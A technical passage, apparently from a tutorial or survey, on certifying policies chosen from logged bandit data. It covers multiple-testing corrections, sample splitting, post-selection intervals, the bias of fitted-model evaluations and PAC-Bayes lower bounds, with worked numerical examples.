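The shares of δ don't have to be equal as long as the analyst fixes them before looking at the log. Suppose the analyst favours "always B" from the start, gives it half of δ, and splits the other half evenly among the other 99 candidates. The bound for "always B" rises from 0.511 to 0.537, while the bound for any other candidate with the same results would fall only from 0.511 to 0.507.

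### Certifying the winner on held-out records

Sample splitting removes the need to correct the bound for the number of candidate policies. The analyst chooses a policy using 5,000 of the records and computes the bound for that policy on the other 5,000. Those records had no influence on the choice, so the ordinary bound for a fixed policy applies. If the held-out half has the same reward rate, with 300 rewarded B records, and λ is 1/√5,000, the bound is 0.521. The analyst can search the first half by any method, including hunches and algorithms whose candidate policies nobody could list.

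If both repairs have the same estimate of 0.60, the number of candidates determines which gives the higher bound. Holding out half the records has the same effect on the bound as doubling ln(1/δ), provided λ is chosen to suit each case. The union bound doubles ln(1/δ) when the number of candidates equals 1/δ, which is 20 here. The union bound is therefore higher with fewer than 20 candidates, and the held-out bound is higher with more.

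In practice the two estimates usually differ, because selection inflates the winner's estimate used in the union bound, while the held-out bound uses an estimate from data that played no part in the selection. In the opening example, with 100 independent candidates all worth 0.60, the winner's estimate on the full log is about 0.66. The union bound lowers that to about 0.567, still below the true value. The held-out estimate averages 0.60 and gives a bound of about 0.521. So the union bound can give a higher bound even with 100 candidates if they are close in value and their errors are largely independent. Splitting the data does better when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, or when the candidates are near-copies of each other. In both cases selection inflates the winner's estimate only slightly, but the union bound still corrects for all 100 candidates.

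Splitting also leaves fewer records for choosing the policy. Estimates from 5,000 records are about 1.4 times as noisy as estimates from 10,000, so the analyst picks an inferior policy more often. Holding out 8,000 records would raise the bound to 0.537 but leave only 2,000 for choosing the policy.

The held-out half supports only one test at the full error rate δ. Suppose the winner misses the required threshold, and the analyst picks another policy from the first half and tests it on the same held-out records. With δ = 0.05, ten such tests of useless policies, if they were independent, would produce at least one false pass about 40% of the time. The analyst can correct for this by planning ten tests and giving each an error rate of δ/10. The correction works even if later candidates depend on earlier failures, as long as the analyst learns only that a policy failed and stops at the first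 pass, because the first half then determines the sequence of policies to try. If the analyst also sees each estimate, or which records caused the failure, the next policy can be tailored to the held-out half, and dividing δ by ten no longer guarantees an overall error rate of at most δ.

### Step-down tests

When several candidates do well, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. Holm's step-down procedure, from 1979, applies when the analyst has fixed a claim about each candidate, such as "this policy's value is above 0.50", and wants to know which claims the data support. Each claim gets a *p-value*, a number that, if the claim is false, falls below any given level α with probability at most α. With 100 claims, Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with δ/100, the next smallest with δ/99, and so on. It accepts each claim whose p-value is below its threshold and stops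 at the first one that isn't.

The thresholds can rise without adding risk because accepting a true claim leaves fewer claims that could be false. Suppose m of the claims are false. Just before the procedure first accepts a false claim, all m false claims remain, so the threshold is at most δ/m. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the m false claims to have a p-value of δ/m or less, and by the union bound this happens with probability at most δ.

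In the running example with λ = 0.01, the claim that "always B" is worth more than 0.50 has a p-value of 0.00067. This is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005, so the claim fails, consistent with the bound of 0.497, which is below 0.50. Holm's procedure would accept the claim if at least 26 other candidates had already passed. For the claim with the smallest p-value, Holm's threshold is δ/100, the same as Bonferroni's.

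*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses Holm's procedure to choose among 24 language-model configurations, which combine six models, two system prompts and two sets of sampling rules. Three other language models judge every response, and their combined score runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when they disagree. The aim is to choose a configuration with a high *floor*, a score that at least 90% of its responses reach.

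The method first uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor for each configuration, set at the 7.5th percentile of that configuration's scores. It then draws 2,500 fresh prompts and counts how many responses fall below each floor. If a floor were too high, at least 10% of responses would tend to fall below it, so a count well under 250 is evidence that the floor is sound. An exact binomial calculation turns each count into a p-value, and the method picks the highest floor that passes Holm's procedure.

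In a worked example, nine configurations pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00208. The tenth p-value, 0.00289, is too large for Bonferroni but below Holm's threshold at that step, 0.05/15 = 0.00333. That configuration has the highest proposed floor of those that pass, 62.4, so it is chosen under Holm but not under Bonferroni, even though the evidence for it is weaker than for the other nine.

Over 500 trials, the average certified floor was 62.4 with Holm's procedure and 60.9 with Bonferroni. Holm's procedure returned no choice in 2.4% of trials, compared with 5.6% for Bonferroni. The chosen floor was valid 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%. Picking the configuration with the highest raw 10th percentile, with no correction for the winner's curse, gave an average floor of 62.6, but the true 10th percentile of those configurations averaged 60.7.

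This guarantee covers the scores that a fixed panel of judges gives on a fixed mixture of benchmarks, rather than a policy's value. Shihab and colleagues state that it does not extend to human preference, harm or performance after deployment. Each configuration answered the test prompts itself, so the method did not need importance weights. Using Holm's procedure on logged data requires a valid p-value for each policy, which a bound such as logarithmic smoothing can supply.

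### Intervals designed for winners

The union bound allocates as much of δ to candidates with almost no chance of being selected as to serious contenders. *Post-selection inference* is the branch of statistics that tries to correct for the selection that actually took place. Zrnic and Fithian's *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) keeps the simultaneous guarantee but makes the intervals narrow for the winner and its close rivals and wide for the rest.

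Some methods give a guarantee that holds for each possible winner, which is stronger than validity on average over the winners. Suppose policy P wins in 96% of logs and its bound always holds when it wins. Policy Q is weaker and wins in the other 4%, only when its estimate is so far above its true value that its bound fails. The procedure is right in 96% of logs, so it counts as a valid 95% certificate, even though it is wrong every time Q wins. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that someone asking about one particular drug after it has won a trial needs a guarantee that holds given that this drug won. Simultaneous bounds don't provide that guarantee, but sample splitting does, because the held-out records are independent of which policy won.

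The *polyhedral method* provides a conditional guarantee without setting aside any records for choosing the policy. It uses the distribution that the winner's estimate would have across logs in which that policy won. The method is weak when policies nearly tie. If the winner scored 0.66 and the runner-up 0.65, the winner needed at least 0.65 to win. Given that it won, a score just above 0.65 is unsurprising even if its true value is very low, so the method can rule out few low values. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the resulting intervals have infinite expected length. A hybrid method reduces this problem by combining the conditional correction with simultaneous intervals, but Bakshi and colleagues point out that it no longer exactly controls the conditional error rate.

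Their own remedy adds a little randomness to the choice. Better-scoring candidates are more likely to win, but the top one doesn't always win, and the analyst sets in advance how much selection quality to sacrifice. In a simulation with normally distributed data, the polyhedral intervals were about six times as long as the randomised method's. Data splitting gave intervals closer in length to the randomised method's but chose noticeably worse candidates. A version of Zrnic and Fithian's approach achieved the intended coverage on average over winners but not conditional on which candidate won, as the theory predicts.

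Near-ties also cause trouble when the target is the value of the best possible policy instead of the value of the chosen one. The best value is a maximum, which has a kink where two policies tie, so the usual normal approximation can fail there. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, identifies when this happens for multi-step decisions and develops intervals that remain valid when policies tie. Wei's intervals and the randomised method both rely on large-sample theory, whereas the union bound and the held-out test can use a bound that holds at every sample size.

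### When a fitted model does the evaluation

All these repairs assume that the estimate would be right on average for a policy fixed in advance. Many published evaluations don't meet that condition, because they fill in the missing rewards with a fitted model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of the 55 papers, 53 measured the improvement with a fitted model, and in 35 of those the same model had also chosen the policy. Only nine reported confidence intervals, and none of the nine accounted for the search over policies. The proportions may differ in other journals, and a language model did the first screening from titles and abstracts.

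Bastani and colleagues tested how large this error can be by simulating the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, for which earlier papers had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal factor and a location factor. Some people did better everywhere and some places were better for everyone, but no one benefited more than anyone else from being in a particular place. Because every location was filled to capacity, no assignment could change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 more, and then used the same models to estimate how much employment had improved. The estimated gain was around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in one of the earlier papers, and smaller with two other types of model, although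 the true gain was zero. The IPW estimates were centred on the true value but varied too much to be useful, because few refugees had happened to go to the location that the new assignment chose for them.

Sample splitting uses one model to choose the policy and another, fitted on separate records, to evaluate it. The two models' random errors are independent, so this removes the part of the optimistic bias that comes from random noise. But if both models are wrong in the same way, the evaluation repeats the error that made the chosen policy look good.

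Bastani and colleagues give an example with a dose between 0 and 1. The true reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the dose increases to, say, 0.9, then drops back to 0 at the maximum dose. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits most doses well, with a mean squared error of about 0.03. A policy based on it chooses the maximum dose, where the predicted reward is 0.95 but the true reward is 0. With enough data, every random half of the records gives practically the same line, so a second model also predicts 0.95.

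A more flexible model can have the same problem, because it needs *regularisation*, which pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to location B, and better-educated refugees there found more work. It is hard to tell from the records whether education helps everywhere or only at B, so a regularised regression splits the effect between the two explanations. The fitted model then recommends B for the well educated and A for everyone else, and predicts a gain even if education helps equally in both places. A model fitted to other records from the same source splits the effect in the same way. Such a model can still be accurate on past cases, because so few of them involve location A.

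Held-out IPW and doubly robust estimates avoid this when the propensities are known, but they can be very noisy. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the refugee-matching researchers, reanalyses the real data from their original study, in which 33.7% of refugees had found work. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. A self-normalised IPW estimate gave 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8, and a doubly robust estimate gave 9.6, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Across other versions of the analysis, most intervals excluded zero, and the model's estimates were not consistently higher than the others.

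So the model in the original study does not seem to have overestimated the gain by much, though this finding covers only one application. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have made its predictions too cautious. The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that a model can predict a large gain where there is none, so the model's own estimate cannot guarantee a gain. They say the simulation does not show that the original policies were ineffective. The intervals from the original data are also wide enough that an analyst requiring 95% confidence in an improvement would have reached different decisions depending on the estimator.

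### Choosing a policy that can pass the test

A valid test on held-out records may reject a good policy because the estimate is too noisy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, proposes taking the test into account when choosing the policy. The search uses both the predicted improvement and the expected *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its IPW estimate. A related idea is to choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

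The policies with the highest z-scores stay close to the logging policy. Moving halfway from the logging policy to a new one halves both the improvement and the noise, so it leaves the z-score unchanged. The z-score rises when the policy moves further in cases where the predicted benefit is large relative to the noise, and less far elsewhere. The result is usually a randomised policy that does more to avoid bad actions than to pick the best one.

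Bastani and colleagues tested the method on an experiment in which a pharmacy chain had sent patients one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination, or none. They trained models on about 475,000 patients and held out about 203,000. The models predicted that sending each patient the message that looked best would raise the vaccination rate by 20% in relative terms, but the IPW estimate on the held-out patients was 3.5% and not statistically significant. A policy from the new method had a similar estimated gain and was statistically significant at the 95% level. Another was significant at the 99% level but had only half the estimated gain.

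As that last comparison shows, an analyst who wants a policy more likely to pass has to accept a smaller expected improvement, because beyond the policy with the highest z-score, any increase in expected improvement lowers the z-score. The method also needs a clean test. Its own models were far too optimistic about the policies it proposed, and the two successful policies in the flu study were singled out by their results on the held-out patients, which brings back some of the winner's curse. To obtain a certificate, the analyst has to settle on one policy before looking at the held-out rewards, as the paper recommends, or divide δ among the policies tested.

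## How does PAC-Bayes cover every policy the learner could return?

A learning algorithm usually searches an infinite class of policies. For example, each policy might choose B whenever a score exceeds a threshold, which can be any number between 0 and 1. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid dividing δ among so many policies by covering probability distributions over them. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes these bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to any set, finite or infinite. However, the learner has to return a distribution over policies instead of a single policy.

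"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". "Bayes" refers to a pair of distributions over rules. The analyst fixes the *prior* P before seeing the log, while the *posterior* Q may depend on the log in any way. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) points out that the posterior doesn't have to be derived from the prior by Bayes' rule. The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, and a badly chosen one lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

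### Policies as mixtures of rules

A decision rule d assigns one action d(x) to each context x. The *Gibbs policy* π_Q draws a new rule from Q for each decision and follows it, so it takes action a in context x with probability

π_Q(a | x) = Pr( d(x) = a ), where d is drawn from Q.

The logging policy in the running example is a mixture of two deterministic rules. For each case, it could draw "always A" with probability 0.9 or "always B" with probability 0.1. In 2023, Sakhi and colleagues proved that some mixture of deterministic rules reproduces any policy, so considering only mixtures excludes no policies as long as the class of rules is rich enough.

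PAC-Bayes controls averages over rules, so it helps with a policy only if the policy's value and its estimate are both averages of this kind. The value always is, because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities:

V(π_Q) = E[ V(d) ], where d is drawn from Q.

Only some estimators have the same property. IPW does, because the importance weight is proportional to the target policy's probability. Capping the weight removes this property. Suppose the cap is 5 and Q gives probability one half to each of "always A" and "always B". On a B record, "always B" has a capped weight of 5 and "always A" has a weight of 0, so the average is 2.5. But the mixed policy's own weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which the cap does not change. A bound on the average of the rules' estimates would not apply to the estimate computed from this higher weight.

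London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, avoid the problem by setting a lower limit on the propensity instead. They divide by max(μ(A | X), τ), where τ is a constant, so the policy appears only in the numerator. They rule out the self-normalised estimate because it isn't a sum of independent terms. Implicit exploration needs no change, since it also alters only the propensity.

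Logarithmic smoothing does need a change, because the policy's probability sits inside the logarithm. In 2024, Sakhi and colleagues moved it outside:

V̂_lin(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / λ ] · ln( 1 + λRᵢ / μ(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ).

This equals the original smoothed estimate for a deterministic rule and is slightly lower for a randomised policy. With λ = 0.01, a rewarded B record contributes 4.77 to the estimate for the half-and-half policy, compared with 4.88 under the original formula.

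### Deriving the bound

The proof starts from a single fixed rule d. Let Zᵢ(d) be the weighted reward of record i under that rule, and let

M(d) = Πᵢ ( 1 + λZᵢ(d) ) / ( 1 + λV(d) ).

This is the product from the derivation of logarithmic smoothing, and its mean over possible logs is exactly 1. It can also be written as

M(d) = exp( n [ λV̂_lin(d) − ln(1 + λV(d)) ] ),

so M(d) is very large when the log makes rule d look much better than it is.

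Next, average M(d) over rules drawn from the prior. If P does not depend on the log, we can swap the order of the two averages:

E_log[ E_P M(d) ] = E_P[ E_log M(d) ] = 1.

This step requires the prior P to be chosen without using the log. An analyst who chose P after seeing the log could put all of P's probability on the rule with the largest M(d), and the average over logs could then be far above 1.

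The learner's policy uses Q, not P, so the third step is a change of measure, which Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula supplies. For every Q ≪ P,

E_Q ln M(d) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P M(d),

where the *KL divergence* is

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q ln( Q(d) / P(d) ),

with densities in place of probabilities when the rules form a continuum. To see why the inequality holds, note that the average of M(d) under P is at least the average of M(d)·P(d)/Q(d) under Q, and that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The step needs absolute continuity of the posterior with respect to the prior: Q must give no probability to any set of rules to which P gives none. Otherwise the ratio Q/P doesn't exist and the KL divergence is infinite by definition.

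The change of measure holds for each log separately, without involving any probability over logs, and it holds for all posteriors at once. It therefore applies even to a posterior that an algorithm picked after a long search of that log.

Finally, Markov's inequality applies to E_P M(d), which is never negative and has mean 1. With probability at least 1 − δ it is below 1/δ, and then every posterior satisfies

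E_Q ln M(d) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

The whole error rate δ goes on this one event, so nothing has to be divided among the policies. Substituting the exponential form of M(d), and using the fact that the average of ln(1 + λV(d)) is at most ln(1 + λV(π_Q)), gives the full bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

V(π_Q) ≥ (1/λ) · [ exp( λV̂_lin(π_Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) − 1 ].

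Sakhi and colleagues published this bound in 2024 and note that it can also be derived with a truncation method from Alquier's 2006 thesis. It differs from the bound for one fixed policy only in using the linear estimate and adding the KL term to ln(1/δ). Flynn and colleagues prove a general theorem by the same four steps, and other PAC-Bayes bounds for bandits follow from it by changing the single-rule inequality used at the start.

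### What the KL term costs

Suppose there are 100 candidate rules and the prior gives each a probability of 1/100. A posterior that puts all its probability on "always B" has

KL(Q‖P) = ln( 1 / (1/100) ) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

The bound then contains ln 100 + ln(1/δ) = ln(100/δ), the same term as in the union bound, so λ = 0.01 again gives 0.497.

If the prior gives "always B" a probability of one half, the KL term falls to ln 2, which has the same effect as reserving half of δ for that rule. Unlike the union bound, PAC-Bayes also allows the posterior Q to be spread over several rules. Under a uniform prior on the 100 rules, the KL term is ln 50 if Q is divided equally between two of them and zero if Q is divided equally among all 100.

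With infinitely many rules, the posterior usually has to be spread over many of them. If the prior for the threshold rules is uniform from 0 to 1, a posterior spread evenly over thresholds between 0.37 and 0.38 covers a hundredth of the prior's range, so its KL divergence is again ln 100. Narrowing the interval to a millionth of the range raises the KL divergence only to 13.8.

But a posterior that puts all its probability on the threshold 0.375 gets no certificate. The prior gives any single number zero probability, so the posterior has no density with respect to the prior, and the KL divergence is infinite. In the formula above, this gives a lower bound of −1/λ, or −100 with λ = 0.01. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that PAC-Bayes upper bounds on prediction error become infinite for the same reason.

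Standard neural network training returns a point mass on one set of weights, and a Gaussian prior gives that exact set a probability of zero. To get a finite bound, the analyst can add random noise to the weights, and the certificate then covers the noisy policy.

PAC-Bayes can cover deterministic policies. The KL divergence for "always B" is finite if the prior gives that policy positive probability, as the uniform prior on 100 rules does.

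### How the bounds improved

*PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Contextual Bandits* (Seldin, Auer and colleagues, 2011) introduced the approach for policies that depend on context. The paper studies regret for a system that learns as it acts. Its regret bound grows with √(NI), where N is the number of contexts and I is the mutual information between contexts and actions. Access to the context therefore adds little to the bound when the policy mostly ignores it.

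Flynn and colleagues restate this line of work as lower bounds on reward. If no importance weight can exceed 1/ε, the simplest version, based on a Hoeffding-type inequality, has a penalty of

(1/ε) · √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )

when the analyst fixes its constant at the best value in advance. The Bernstein version uses the fact that the variance of the weighted rewards is at most 1/ε, which reduces the penalty to

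2 · √( (e − 2)( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (εn) ).

The gain comes from moving ε inside the square root. If the logging policy chose uniformly among 1,000 actions, 1/ε would be 1,000, but its square root would be only about 32.

London and Sandler brought PAC-Bayes to learning from a fixed log with policies of the kind that companies train, in which learned parameters give each action a score. Their capped propensities keep the bound finite however small the true propensities are. They convert each rule's result on a record into a loss between 0 and 1, namely one minus τ times the capped weighted reward, and apply a PAC-Bayes bound that McAllester had proved for supervised learning. Written for value, with V̂_τ as the capped estimate and C = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ), their bound is

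V(π_Q) ≥ V̂_τ(π_Q) − √( 2( 1/τ − V̂_τ(π_Q) ) C / ( τ(n − 1) ) ) − 2C / ( τ(n − 1) ).

In the running example, with τ = 0.1 and a KL divergence of ln 100, this gives 0.004, far below the 0.452 from the older Bernstein version. McAllester's bound is tight when the average loss is close to 0, because it uses the average loss in place of the variance. Here the average loss is 1 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.94. A loss between 0 and 1 with that average has a variance of at most 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.056, so the average loss is nearly 17 times the largest possible variance. London and Sandler acknowledge that the variance is sometimes smaller than the mean and that their bound may be loose as a result. They use it mainly to motivate a learning objective.

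In 2023, Sakhi and colleagues replaced McAllester's inequality with one due to Catoni. With C′ = KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ), the result is

V(π_Q) ≥ max over s > 0 of [ exp( sτV̂_τ(π_Q) − C′/n ) − 1 ] / [ τ( eˢ − 1 ) ].

The Catoni-type bound is provably never lower than a slightly improved version of London and Sandler's bound. In the running example, the Catoni-type bound is 0.487 and the improved version is 0.082.

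The same paper also has a Bernstein-type bound that subtracts a constant baseline from every reward, much like a doubly robust estimate whose reward model predicts the same number everywhere. A baseline of 1/2 shifts rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1/2 and 1/2, where their squares are at most 1/4, so the variance term is a quarter of what it would be with no baseline. As with doubly robust estimates, capping then requires an allowance for upward bias, which can be computed only with the logging policy's probability for every action. In the running example, a cap of τ = 0.1 changes no B record's propensity, so the allowance is zero. With one well-chosen constant fixed in advance, the bound is 0.508 with the baseline and 0.442 without it.

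Linear logarithmic smoothing removes the cap, and its bound does not include the largest weight. Sakhi and colleagues (2024) report that this bound is tighter than the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for capped weights, for implicit exploration, and for exponential smoothing, which raises each propensity to a power below 1. For "always B", with λ set to 0.016 in advance, it gives 0.511, the same as the union bound.

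| PAC-Bayes bound for "always B", uniform prior on 100 rules | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding-type, restated by Flynn and colleagues | 0.405 |
| Bernstein-type, restated by Flynn and colleagues | 0.452 |
| London and Sandler | 0.004 |
| Catoni-type, Sakhi and colleagues, 2023 | 0.487 |
| Bernstein-type with baseline 1/2, Sakhi and colleagues, 2023 | 0.508 |
| Linear logarithmic smoothing, Sakhi and colleagues, 2024 | 0.511 |

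The last two are nearly equal here because every B record has the same weight of 10 and the cap does no harm. On the uneven log, where a weight of 1,000 is possible, the capped bounds require a good choice of τ. Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 0.01 goes from 0.497 to 0.491 without requiring a choice of τ.

### A bound for treatment rules

Ishikawa and Tamano apply PAC-Bayes to the choice between two treatments, with a method they call PROWL. They assume strict positivity: in every context, each treatment had a probability of at least ε of appearing in the log. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q ≪ P,

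V*(π_Q) ≥ V̂(π_Q) − (2/ε − 1) · [ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (ηn) + η/8 ].

Here V* is the policy's value measured in true benefit, and η is a *learning rate* that the analyst fixes in advance. (The proof as printed has a sign the wrong way round in one substitution, and reversing it gives the stated result.)

V̂ is a doubly robust estimate. A single record's contribution can range from 1 − 1/ε to 1/ε, and the factor 2/ε − 1 is the width of that range. If ε is 0.1, contributions run from −9 to 10 and the factor is 19. With 10,000 records, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of ln 100, the best fixed learning rate is about 0.078 and the penalty is about 0.37. An estimate of 0.60 would give a lower bound of only 0.23.

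The penalty is large for two reasons. First, the theorem relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance, so the penalty does not shrink when a good reward model reduces the variance. Second, allowing for negative contributions nearly doubles the range. Without a reward model, contributions would run from 0 to 10 and the same argument would give a penalty of 0.195, as in the Hoeffding-type bound above.

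The theorem allows the analyst to fit the reward model on the same log as the policy. A doubly robust estimate is unbiased for every fixed reward model, so Ishikawa and Tamano treat the model's parameters as part of the "rule" and put a joint prior on the policy and these parameters. The KL divergence then accounts for fitting the reward model as well as choosing the policy, so the analyst does not have to set any records aside.

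For a fixed learning rate, exactly one posterior maximises the bound, and it has a closed form. This *Gibbs posterior* multiplies each rule's prior probability by

exp( ηn V̂(d) / (2/ε − 1) )

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With the numbers above, the exponent is about 41 times the estimate. Suppose "always B" has an estimate of 0.60 and the other 99 rules each have an estimate of 0.50. The posterior then gives "always B" about 61 times the probability of any other rule, which comes to 38% of the total. The mixture's estimated value is only 0.538, but its KL divergence is 1.1 instead of 4.6, so its bound is 0.253, compared with 0.230 for "always B" alone.

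This posterior is the best one because the Donsker–Varadhan change-of-measure inequality becomes an equality for it. The linear logarithmic smoothing bound has a maximiser of the same form, with λn in the exponent in place of ηn/(2/ε − 1). With infinitely many rules, the rescaling constant is usually hard to compute, and Flynn and colleagues point to variational approximations and Monte Carlo sampling for working with such posteriors.

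Ishikawa and Tamano account for exaggerated rewards through V*. They assume a known function U of the context, treatment and reward such that the true benefit is always at least R − U. Replacing each reward with R − U, or with 0 if R − U is negative, makes the estimate a lower estimate of true benefit, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. If every reward of 1 in the running example might overstate the benefit by 0.1, the estimate for "always B" falls from 0.60 to 0.54 before the analyst subtracts any penalty.

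One such function comes from a trial of electronic alerts for acute kidney injury. The recorded reward weights survival at 0.60, avoiding dialysis at 0.25 and avoiding progression of the injury at 0.15. People may disagree about these weights, so Ishikawa and Tamano let them vary by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively, with the total fixed at 1, and use the lowest reward any permitted weights give. A patient who survived but needed dialysis and got worse has a recorded reward of 0.60 and a corrected reward of 0.50.

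The correction can change which policy looks best if it reduces the value of one treatment more than the other. Suppose "always A" is worth 0.55 with no exaggeration, while successes under B are worth only 0.9 each. "Always B" then drops from 0.60 to 0.54, below "always A". If U depends only on the context and never exceeds the reward, every policy loses the same amount and the ranking does not change.

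An analyst can't use the log to check that U is large enough, because the log doesn't contain the true benefit. The analyst may estimate U from a separate calibration sample, but then either the estimate or the PAC-Bayes bound can fail. If the estimated U is valid with probability 0.95 and the bound has δ = 0.05, both hold with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

### The logging policy as the prior

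PAC-Bayes needs a prior that doesn't depend on the log. The logging policy can serve as this prior because it was in place before the log existed. London and Sandler point out that a prior can generate the training data as long as it doesn't depend on that data.

The logging policy is also a sensible starting point if the current system is better than choosing at random. If the log contains no convincing evidence for a change, the learner can return the logging policy with a KL penalty of zero. The penalty grows only as the learned policy moves away from the logging policy. Moving away also produces large importance weights, so staying close tends to keep the estimate from becoming noisy.

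Suppose the logging policy chooses the action with the highest score after adding random noise, and the scores depend on a vector of parameters w₀. The analyst can use a Gaussian prior centred on w₀ and a Gaussian posterior centred on a learned vector w, both with standard deviation σ in every direction. The KL divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The KL divergence depends on how far the parameters moved, not on how many there are. Moving the centre by about 3σ loosens the bound as much as picking one rule out of 100. London and Sandler turn the divergence into a training penalty on the squared distance from the logging policy's parameters. The more common penalty on the squared size of w corresponds to a prior centred on zero, where the policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Flynn and colleagues connect the logging-policy prior to Trust Region Policy Optimization and Proximal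 Policy Optimization, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that also discourage large departures from an earlier policy.

A prior other than the logging policy can sometimes give a higher bound. In the running example, the logging policy gives "always B" a probability of 0.1, so "always B" has a KL divergence of ln 10 from this prior and, with λ = 0.01, a bound of 0.520. A prior that gave "always A" and "always B" equal probability would raise the bound to 0.536. The policy that chooses each action half the time has a KL divergence of 0 from the equal prior and 0.51 from the logging policy. An analyst who expects the best policy to be very different from the current one may therefore prefer another prior, as long as they choose it before the log is collected.

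The condition Q ≪ P concerns decision rules, so it doesn't by itself ensure that the log contains the actions those rules take. For example, a uniform prior on 100 rules may include some that take actions the logging policy could never have chosen. If the prior reproduces the logging policy exactly, then in any given context it gives zero probability to actions the logging policy never chooses there, and so does every posterior with a finite KL divergence from the prior.

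## What may be tuned on the data, and which policy does the certificate cover?

The PAC-Bayes bound holds for every posterior at once, so the learner may choose the posterior after searching the log in any way. The proof requires everything else in the formula to be fixed before the log is collected. In practice, analysts also want to tune most of those other ingredients.

| Ingredient | May it depend on the log? | What keeps the bound valid |
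|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Yes, in any way | The KL term already covers it |
| Prior | Only with a correction | Separate records, a list fixed beforehand, or differential privacy |
| λ or learning rate | Only with a correction | A grid, a partition of KL values, or a bound valid for all values |
| Clipping level | Only with a correction | A grid or separate records |
| Class of rules | No | Fix it together with the prior |
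| Reward model | Yes, if the posterior includes it | A joint prior; otherwise separate records |
| Allowance for exaggerated rewards | No | A separate calibration sample |
| δ | No | Fix it, or quote the largest value considered |

Choosing the class of rules is part of choosing the prior, because a rule outside the class has prior probability zero. If an analyst notices in the log that evening visitors prefer B and changes the prior to include a rule for evenings, the prior then depends on the log.

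An analyst whose policy fails at δ = 0.05 might then try δ = 0.10. On the same log, the bound at 0.10 is never lower than the bound at 0.05, so if either bound exceeds the policy's true value, the bound at 0.10 does. The whole procedure therefore errs on at most 10% of logs, and the analyst should quote δ = 0.10 even when the policy passes at 0.05.

### Many posteriors and many policies

The posterior that maximises a PAC-Bayes bound is often hard to compute. Ishikawa and Tamano substitute a family of posteriors based on the hinge loss, which is easier to minimise than a count of wrong decisions. Each setting of a training parameter gives one posterior, which depends on the log. Their Corollary 6 lets the analyst compute the bound for every member of the family and keep the highest, with no correction for the number tried, because the bound holds simultaneously for all posteriors with a finite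 KL divergence from the prior, whether or not they were specified before the log was collected.

The same reasoning applies to penalty weights that affect only training. Sakhi and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier methods that turned a bound into a training objective and then tuned the weight on its penalty. The tuned objective is no longer a lower bound on value, and optimising it can produce a policy worse than the logging policy. But an analyst can still tune the weight freely and then compute a valid PAC-Bayes bound for the resulting posterior.

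If the available bounds cover only policies fixed in advance, dividing δ by the number of policies does not make them valid for a list written after seeing the log. Suppose no context occurs twice in the running example, and 4,950 of the 9,000 A records earned a reward. The analyst writes a policy that repeats the logged action wherever it earned a reward, switches to the other action wherever it did not, and chooses A in every new context. The IPW estimate for this policy is 1.15, although no policy can be worth more than 1. On new cases the policy earns about 0.55, the same as "always A". If the analyst's list has three policies, the logarithmic smoothing bound for this one is still 1.08 after dividing δ by three.

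PAC-Bayes bounds penalise this kind of memorising. A prior that assigns A or B to each context by a fair coin toss gives the policy's choices in the 10,000 logged contexts a probability of 2 to the power −10,000. A posterior confined to rules that make those choices therefore has a KL divergence of about 6,931 from that prior. With λ = 0.01, the bound is −49.

A software implementation can easily break the condition on the prior. For their simulations, Ishikawa and Tamano approximate the posterior with a finite library of candidate rules, some of which come from models fitted to the same sample. A prior spread over that library depends on the sample, which Corollary 6 doesn't allow. The bound used to choose the learning rate therefore does not have the stated guarantee. The paper's performance figures are unaffected because they come from independent test samples.

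### Choosing λ

A bound with a fixed λ can fail in up to 5% of logs, and different values of λ can fail in different logs. Keeping the highest of several bounds therefore raises the error rate. The simplest correction is to fix a grid of λ values beforehand and divide δ among them.

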